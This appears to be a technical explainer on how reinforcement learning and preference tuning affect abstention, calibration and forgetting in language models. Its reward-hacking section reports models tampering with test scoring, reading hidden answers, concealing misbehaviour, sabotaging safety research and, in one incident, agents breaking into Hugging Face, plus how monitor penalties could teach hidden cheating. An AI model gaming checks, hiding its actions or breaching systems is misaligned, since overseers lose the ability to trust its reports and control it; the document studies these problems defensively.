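A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns r_i, and the rewards in its group have mean r̄ and standard deviation s, the attempt gets the weight

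$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Training makes an attempt more probable if its weight is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, of which two are right, five are wrong and three are "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answers get a weight of +2 and the other eight attempts get −0.5. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. If all ten attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training thus discourages abstaining on problems the model sometimes gets right, but a habit of always answering can carry over to problems it cannot solve.

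### Evidence that models stop declining

OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, showed this kind of pattern in 2025. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published that April, reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last column of the table is 100% minus the two reported rates, assuming both are shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
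|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The newer o3 gave more right answers than o1, but its wrong answers increased by more. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer gives o1 a score of 31 per 100 questions and o3 a score of 26. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and it had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. It said more research was needed to explain the results. All three models went through large-scale reinforcement learning and may differ in many other ways, so the table can't show that RLVR caused the extra errors.

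Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide better evidence in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion weights on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Before and after training, they gave the models questions that have no answer, such as word problems missing a necessary number, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. All four models declined less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 30% of the unanswerable word problems to declining 8%, and the other three declined 1% or fewer after training.

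*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, questions about events after a model's training, and requests that leave out a crucial detail. In one such request, the user wants to know how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary assistants they were built from, and they did worse even in maths and science.

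The 24% comes from two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, that learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on text from other reasoning models. It suggests that a habit of answering can pass from one model to another through examples, but it does not measure the effect of RLVR, although people often cite it as an effect of reinforcement learning. To examine RLVR, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the public checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model trained by SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Abstention mostly improved during SFT and DPO and got worse during RLVR. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply during SFT.

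Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from models' internal states, which contain information about whether a problem is solvable even when the model answers it. Models may therefore struggle less to recognise a bad question than to act on that recognition, and a reward can change how they act. A system prompt that described when to abstain also improved the results in AbstentionBench. The benchmark used a small language model to identify abstentions, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

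### Adding problems without answers

Shi and colleagues also tested a remedy. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems to make them unsolvable, for instance by deleting a condition or making one ambiguous, and replaced 10% of the training problems with these. The model received a reward of 1 for solving a solvable problem or declining an unsolvable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares ordinary RLVR with RLVR on this mixed training set.

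| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models learned to decline unanswerable questions with little loss of accuracy on MATH-500, a general test of mathematics. The larger losses on the AMC competition are less certain because it has only 40 questions. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, but when the share was 30%, it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions on average. A share of 1% was too small to teach any of the models to decline.

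A short calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose the model thinks a problem has a probability q of being unanswerable and that, if it does have an answer, the model has a probability p of finding it. Declining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)p, so declining pays when

$$p<\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the model can't tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones and 10% are unanswerable, it does best to decline whenever p is below 11%. If half are unanswerable, it does best to decline every time. Real models can partly tell them apart, but the results are in the direction this calculation implies. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems in the set to 45% when they made up half of it.

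A question like "When was Jane Okafor born?" has an answer, so q is close to zero and the formula still favours guessing, however unlikely the model is to be right. This reward therefore teaches a model to notice defective questions rather than gaps in its own knowledge. Shi and colleagues claim more because three of the models also declined 70% to 99% of the unanswerable factual questions in a set called SelfAware. But one of those questions asks where all aliens are located, which nobody knows. The researchers also measured accuracy only on maths, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware with no drop in measured accuracy.

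The rewritten problems contain errors too. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and found that about 87% were correct. If a problem is still solvable after the rewrite, training rewards the model for giving up on it.

### Whether newer reasoning models still guess

The effect still appears when the reward gives abstention too little weight. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested models that have to recognise a person from a photo, a voice recording or a text clue and then answer a question using that person's profile. Sometimes none of the supplied profiles belongs to the right person, and the model should say so. RLVR raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on answerable questions from 38.6% to 47.8%, but correct abstention fell from 22.6% to 7.2%. The share of answerable questions that the model declined also fell, from about 18% to 2%. The model had become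 more willing to answer overall, and its combined score for right answers and correct abstentions fell slightly. SFT on 10,000 examples changed abstention much less.

Commercial models had the same weakness on this test. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a recent model, correctly abstained only 9.2% of the time at its medium reasoning setting and 4.5% at its high setting. Google has not published the rewards it used, so the cause can't be identified from these figures.

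On other tests, newer reasoning models are more cautious. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions, for example, and Gemini 4 Argon rarely gives wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. Reasoning models can evidently learn to abstain, but how well a model abstains on one kind of question is weak evidence of how well it will abstain on another.

Studies disagree on whether SFT followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews one study in which SFT followed by RLVR reduced hallucination, while either stage alone increased it. Another study in the review found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after SFT. A developer can check the effect on a particular model by testing it for abstention immediately before and after RLVR.

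### When a model learns to cheat

A checker can also reward an attempt that doesn't do the task, a problem called reward hacking. In programming, for example, a model may earn full marks by returning the outputs that the tests check for without computing them, or by stopping the tests from running.

Reinforcement learning can make a rare form of cheating common. Suppose that honest attempts at a hard task pass 10% of the time, that cheating always passes, and that the model cheats in 1% of its attempts. If each round of training made the model imitate its passing attempts, it would cheat in 9% of attempts after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, it would still cheat in less than 2% of attempts after three rounds. Loopholes are therefore most dangerous on tasks that the model usually fails without cheating.

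In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the damage can go well beyond bad code. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with exploitable tests, and gave the models hints about the loopholes. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and behaved well in training for strategic reasons, although they had been rewarded only for code that passed the tests. This is a case of emergent misalignment, which can also follow narrow fine-tuning on bad examples. Two later studies, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) and *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), summarise the experiment and build on it.

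Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and told the model about two ways to cheat. Most runs learned to cheat within one pass through the problems. The researchers measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, eight from conversations with an automated auditor and two from role-plays in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

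This set-up makes cheating unusually likely. Most real training tasks have an honest solution, and developers don't normally describe the loopholes. The experiments show what can follow once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often ordinary training leads to this.

### Changes to training that stopped the spread

The most direct change is to fix the tests. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes, the model did not learn to cheat and its misalignment stayed low. But they knew what the loopholes were, and a developer with thousands of training tasks may not know.

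Another method, inoculation prompting, leaves the loopholes open. During training, developers tell the model in the prompt that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but it is following instructions, which seems to weaken the link it learned in pretraining between cheating and bad character. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's experiment, and the company has begun using it to train Claude. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, it reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. But they also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in the models tested.

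MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to correct the damage afterwards with RLHF on chat-style prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agents, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed it.

Inoculation can leave similar traces. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When they later repeated that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time if it had been trained on its own responses and 22% if it had been trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding the reasoning behind each answer to the training data lowered the rate from 18% to 3%. These experiments used SFT. The remaining risk may be smaller with reinforcement learning, which usually trains a model on its own attempts, including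 the reasoning. It is still worth testing for, because ordinary users may accidentally write something close to the inoculation prompt. For example, one of Jose and Stastny's prompts gave passing the tests as the only goal, as a hurried programmer might.

Jose and Stastny hoped to get the same protection from documents instead of prompts. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 generated documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but these statements were a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it. It was quicker to learn to cheat and ended up more misaligned, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny think that documents can add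 a new association but don't easily override an old one. In support of this, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views adopted those views when they learned to cheat.

### Cheating by recent commercial models

Outside testers have also found reward hacking in finished models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tested o3 in 2025 and detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of attempts, according to the system card. The rate varied widely between tasks. On one task, in which o3 had to make a program run faster, it tampered with the scoring in five of 24 attempts.

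In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Sol exploited faults in the test environment and used strategies the tasks prohibited, sometimes to access hidden tests or answers. This made it almost impossible to measure the model's capability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model can complete half the time. The estimate for Sol depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating.

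| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. A team that compares checkpoints by their scores has the same problem, since the pass rate may rise because of better programming or more cheating.

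OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its report on GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World. It told METR about incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. Reinforcement learning with faulty checkers is a plausible cause, but METR does not identify the cause and notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review covered confidential information and did not alter its conclusions.

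A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Sullivan and Koller cite the incident as a reason to worry about losing the ability to read models' reasoning. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. That resembles reward hacking, but the finding doesn't identify which part of the agents' training led to it.

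### Choosing between remedies

Stronger checkers should come first, because they remove the reward for cheating and improve the training signal for honest work. Developers can keep some tests out of the model's reach and run submitted code where it can't alter the scoring. Inoculation is better suited to the loopholes that remain. It limits the effect of cheating on the model's other behaviour, but a model that still cheats on programming tasks is unreliable for programming.

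Penalizing a model when a monitor detects cheating is riskier, because the model could learn either to cheat less or to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and the detected rate would fall in both cases. METR raises this concern about future models and says it would worry more if obvious misbehaviour became much rarer. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against what models write in their reasoning, since such training would pressure them to hide their intentions.

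Unanswerable problems and penalties for wrong answers discourage different kinds of guessing. Unanswerable problems teach a model to notice when a question is defective. Ten per cent is a sensible starting share, but developers should also test the model on answerable questions in the same subjects to catch needless refusals. A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing when the question is sound but the model doesn't know the answer. In the earlier example with ten attempts, subtracting one point for each wrong answer changes the weight of "I don't know" from −0.5 to about +0.4, while right answers get +1.7 and wrong ones −0.9. The size of the penalty determines how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know". Developers can also reward accurate statements of confidence.

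Penalizing wrong answers may lead a model to stop trying. If it solves a type of problem only 10% of the time, it loses an average of 0.8 points per attempt, so it may learn to decline all such problems before it has learned to solve them. Adding the penalty only after accuracy levels off might avoid this. Shi and colleagues scored both wrong answers and needless refusals as zero, so their results don't show how well a penalty would work.

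Developers still need to audit the training tasks, whichever of these choices they make. The audit should begin with attempts that passed, since training reinforces those. If 1% of passing attempts involve cheating, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Developers can also use Jose and Stastny's method of adding a few tasks with deliberately wrong tests, purely for measurement. No honest solution can pass these tests, so every pass points to a loophole. Developers should exclude these tasks from the reward, because rewarding passes on them would teach the model to cheat.

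## Keeping a model's confidence informative

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model when not to answer, but people still need to know how far to trust the answers it gives. Suppose a pharmacy's software sends a model's answers straight to customers when its confidence is at least 95%, and sends the rest to a pharmacist. This works only if nearly all the answers sent straight to customers are right. Post-training can make a model very confident in wrong answers as well as right ones, so wrong answers could reach customers without a pharmacist seeing them.

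### Token probability, stated confidence and abstention

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that "confidence" can mean the probabilities a model gives its tokens, a statement such as "I'm 80% sure", or behaviour such as hedging and abstaining. Token probabilities come directly from the calculation that produces the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often use the geometric mean

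$$\bar p=(p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_T)^{1/T}$$

where p_t is the probability of token t and T is the number of tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1, the whole answer has a probability of 0.72 and a geometric mean of about 0.90.

A model's stated confidence can disagree with its token probabilities. A model that always replies "Canberra, but I'm only 60% sure" gives nearly 100% probability to every token of that reply, including the "60". Most users see only the text, so stated confidence and abstention affect them most. Token probabilities matter to developers and in software that uses them to filter answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities in post-trained models, though it can change with the wording of the prompt.

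### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Pretraining calibrates token probabilities because miscalibration raises the loss. Suppose a kind of sentence continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.76. One that gives it 70% has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible, so training lowers the probability toward 70%.

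Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining encourages a weak form of calibration, at a single probability threshold. Their argument does not extend to a low expected calibration error (ECE), which requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of OpenAI's hallucination paper, described the same result in a talk about the paper, saying that GPT-4's base model was very well calibrated and that post-training reduced both its hallucinations and its calibration. GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer open models show a similar pattern.

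### Confident errors in five pairs of models

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 trivia questions. The models always chose the most probable token, and the study measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The table shows how many wrong answers had a confidence of at least 95%, and what percentage of all answers at that confidence level were wrong, calculated from the study's counts.

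| Model | Confident errors | Increase | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14× | 4% → 25% | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35× | 3% → 26% | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 16× | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10× | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 20× | 4% → 23% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

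The post-trained models were highly confident in far more answers, including right ones, which accounts for part of the 10- to 35-fold increase in highly confident errors. The share of highly confident answers that were wrong matters more to the pharmacy, and it rose three- to tenfold. Errors would have stayed below 5% of the answers above the confidence cutoff with all five base models, but with none of the post-trained models.

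The errors seem genuine. Two annotators checked 500 and confirmed 493 as falsehoods, such as the claim that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. When Huang and colleagues repeated the questions with random sampling, about 68% of the confident errors persisted, so a check that compares repeated answers would miss many of them. None of the five methods they tried after training removed more than about 8% of the confident errors. One of these, a prompt that asked for uncertainty, removed under 6% and lost about a third of the confident right answers. These tests are harsh because they cover only errors that were already above the 95% line.

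To see when the problem develops, the researchers tested the public checkpoints of Tülu 3, the model whose abstention mostly got worse during RLVR.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13% |

Confident errors increased at every stage, although RLVR barely changed the share that were wrong. The stages differed in data as well as training objective, so the comparison can't show how much of each increase comes from the objective.

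### How far to trust these figures

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The study is a preprint, it tested only models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and some of its figures conflict. In the main comparison, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768, about 35-fold. In another comparison, which used the same number of questions to test the effect of chat formatting, they rise from 92 to 924, about tenfold. Post-training lowers accuracy by about 8 to 11 percentage points in the main comparison, but accuracy rises in a breakdown by question set.

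The formatting test also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Huang and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the increase to changes in the weights, not to the chat format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. But the base Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors, while the post-trained model made 637 with the chat format and 108 without it. Removing the format therefore eliminated about 85% of the increase for Llama-3-8B, about two-thirds for Qwen3-8B, and half for Mistral-7B. Even without the format, the post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models, so formatting is only part of the explanation.

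The geometric mean of token probabilities has weaknesses as a measure of confidence. A three-token answer with a mean of 0.95 has a probability of only about 0.86 as a whole, so a calibrated model could be wrong on up to 14% of such answers. Long replies can also hide overconfidence, because uncertainty about the wording around the answer can lower the mean. This happened with one version of Mistral-7B, which gave answers of about 10 to 13 tokens after SFT. It made only 13 confident errors, compared with the base model's 186, but with the confidence threshold at 80% it made more than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

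### Why DPO can push confidence without limit

DPO's loss offers one explanation for the growing confidence. For a prompt x with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The margin Δ measures how far training has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when βΔ is 0, 0.13 when it is 2, 0.018 when it is 4 and 0.0003 when it is 8. It keeps falling and never reaches zero, so a wider margin always lowers the loss, even if the model has no knowledge that would justify it. Huang and colleagues argue that a model without the relevant fact will widen the margin by concentrating its probability on whichever token already leads.

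This shows a pressure towards overconfidence, but not how strong the effect will be. The pressure fades quickly as βΔ grows. When βΔ is 4, the slope of the loss is less than 4% of its initial value. The pressure also depends on the data containing only one verdict for each pair. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair and both verdicts are in the data, the loss is lowest when βΔ is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A wide margin also doesn't necessarily mean high confidence in any answer. If the rejected response becomes a hundred times less probable and the chosen response's probability doesn't change, Δ still grows by 4.6.

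To limit the margin, Huang and colleagues replace the loss with

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\,M)\bigr),\qquad M=3.8\,e^{-H/\ln|V|}$$

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the reference model's predictions, which measures how widely they spread probability over tokens. The cap M is 3.8 if the reference model puts all its probability on one token and about 1.4 if it gives every token equal probability. Once βΔ reaches the cap, widening the margin no longer lowers the loss.

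They compared the two losses in a deliberate stress test, with ten passes of DPO on an already post-trained Mistral-7B.

| Passes | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Reduction | Accuracy, standard and capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6%, 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8%, 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8%, 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9%, 47.6% |

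The 35.3% reduction is the best result in the test and appears only after eight passes. A developer could get most of the benefit by stopping standard DPO after one pass, which left 1,630 confident errors and the same accuracy. Even with the cap, calibration worsened over the ten passes, with ECE rising from 0.28 to 0.36, compared with 0.41 under standard DPO. For Qwen3-8B, margins did not grow uncontrollably under standard DPO and the cap made little difference, so the theoretical problem doesn't always appear in practice.

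### Whether a good model should stay calibrated

Kalai and colleagues object that calibration to the pretraining data is the wrong goal for a finished model. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" instead of inventing people's birthdays is less calibrated in this sense but more reliable.

High token probability can also be reasonable when a model does answer. Suppose the evidence a model has seen makes Canberra 60% likely to be the right answer and Sydney 40%. If the model picks each answer in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time. If it always says Canberra, it is right 60% of the time and its answers are more consistent. Training that rewards accuracy therefore pushes the probability of "Canberra" towards 100%. That probability then measures how likely the model is to say "Canberra" rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

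This doesn't excuse the confident errors, since a user who sees only "Canberra" gets no warning. But it does mean developers don't have to preserve the base model's token probabilities if they provide a better signal of confidence. Vempala suggests aiming for "behavioral calibration", in which a model says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below a threshold suited to the context. Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately.

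### Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

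$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected score is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. If that chance is 60%, a model that states 0.6 scores 0.36 on average, while one that states 1 scores only 0.2. A model that states p scores p² on average, which rises with p, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also maximizes its expected score.

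The correctness term is essential because, with the squared penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty could bring this problem back even with the correctness term. If developers replaced the squared penalty with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The squared penalty avoids this because it can never exceed the one point for being right.

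Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs that contained the information needed to answer it. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
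|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The base model was badly calibrated here because the test used stated confidence, which pretraining doesn't calibrate. With the right-or-wrong reward, accuracy was 63% and the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37, which is what one would expect from a model that claims about 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the gap on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Its ECE on the other datasets was still 0.21, so a team can't assume that calibration learned on one kind of question will hold on another.

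Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers told the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was still 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, its ECE was 0.09, and it used fewer than half as many tokens. A separate classifier that estimated the confidence of the model's answers did nearly as well on HotpotQA (0.07) as the RLCR model with the analysis, but it required a second large model.

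In a similar experiment on mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding a short round of SFT on examples of uncertainty analysis improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% with RLCR alone to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the SFT made the model lose some of what it had learned.

### Rewarding a model for holding back

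*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-way reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

They compared this with abstention fine-tuning, which relabels unknown facts as "I don't know", as Gekhman and colleagues did. A fact counted as unknown if none of 256 sampled responses was right. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of factual questions, when the model had no documents to consult.

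| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstention fine-tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

With the three-way reward, the model declined about as many questions as it did after abstention fine-tuning, but it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. It had evidently learned better which questions to decline. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward led to 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. When the model had relevant documents, the differences were 7.8 and 28.9. With documents, the three-way reward is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

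Abstention fine-tuning reduced accuracy much more on questions unlike those in its training data. On the GSM8K maths problems, the fine-tuned model withheld 91.3% of its answers and got 2.4% right. The original model got 83.0% right, and the model trained with the three-way reward got 84.6% and withheld 2.7%. The "I don't know" examples were probably not the only cause, because ordinary SFT on the same questions also reduced accuracy, to 16.3%. Both methods trained the model on reference answers without its own reasoning. When Wei and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on its own reasoning, ending in either the right answer or "I don't know", it got 79.5% right and withheld under 1%.

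Fixed labels also go out of date as the model learns. Wei and colleagues tried using the labels in the three-way reward as well, giving a point for abstaining on questions the model had originally failed every time. This slightly lowered the net score.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a and the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 is greater than a. These results are for a single set of questions that came with documents.

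| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0, which gave the best net score. But the net score subtracts only one point for each wrong answer. If it subtracted three, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, with 3.1 points per 100 questions compared with −1.6 for the model trained with a reward of 0.

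In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li varied the penalty for wrong answers during training. On logic puzzles, models trained with a higher penalty made fewer errors and were right more often when they answered. The researchers also tested leading models on standard benchmarks, using prompts that warned of severe penalties for wrong answers. These models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained too little when told the penalty, so stating a penalty in the prompt seems to be a weak substitute for training with one.

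### Choosing and checking a signal

A three-way reward builds one threshold into a model, which suits a product in which all errors do about the same harm. Stated confidence is more flexible, because a pharmacy and a quiz app can use the same model, with the pharmacy accepting only answers above 95% and the quiz app accepting all of them. But the model must be well calibrated on the questions each customer asks, and RLCR's results on unfamiliar datasets show that this calibration can't be assumed.

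A team should therefore test the signal it plans to use on its own questions and in the product's exact format, since chat formatting alone changed the number of confident errors severalfold. If 5% of the answers above the pharmacy's confidence threshold are wrong, a sample of 400 of them will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points of the true rate. The team should also record how many answers are above the threshold, because a model that never reports 95% confidence makes no errors above it but sends every question to the pharmacist.

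## Fine-tuning a finished model for a new use

Few organisations can afford to train a large language model, so many adapt someone else's. A pharmacy, for example, might fine-tune a general assistant on a few thousand of its own replies to customers. The model gets better at answering the pharmacy's questions, but the training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. It may get worse at arithmetic, refuse fewer dangerous requests or, more rarely, give hostile answers to questions unrelated to medicines. The pharmacy would not find these problems if it tested the model only on pharmacy questions.

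### How far a model moves and how much it forgets

Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts it. The best they found was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the tuned model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}$$

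The sum covers every possible response y. Suppose customers ask about a medicine the pharmacy has, and the original model replies "In stock" 80% of the time and "Available" 20% of the time. The table shows the KL divergence for different percentages after fine-tuning.

| "In stock" | "Available" | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.36 |
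| 1% | 99% | 3.19 |

All four models are equally accurate, so a model can change a lot without becoming more accurate. If every reply in the pharmacy's SFT data says "Available", SFT pushes the model towards the bottom row. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers gives both wordings the same reward, so it doesn't push the model to change their proportions. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes the same problem in a simplified mathematical model, where fitting the style of new examples disrupts earlier decisions even though every example is correct.

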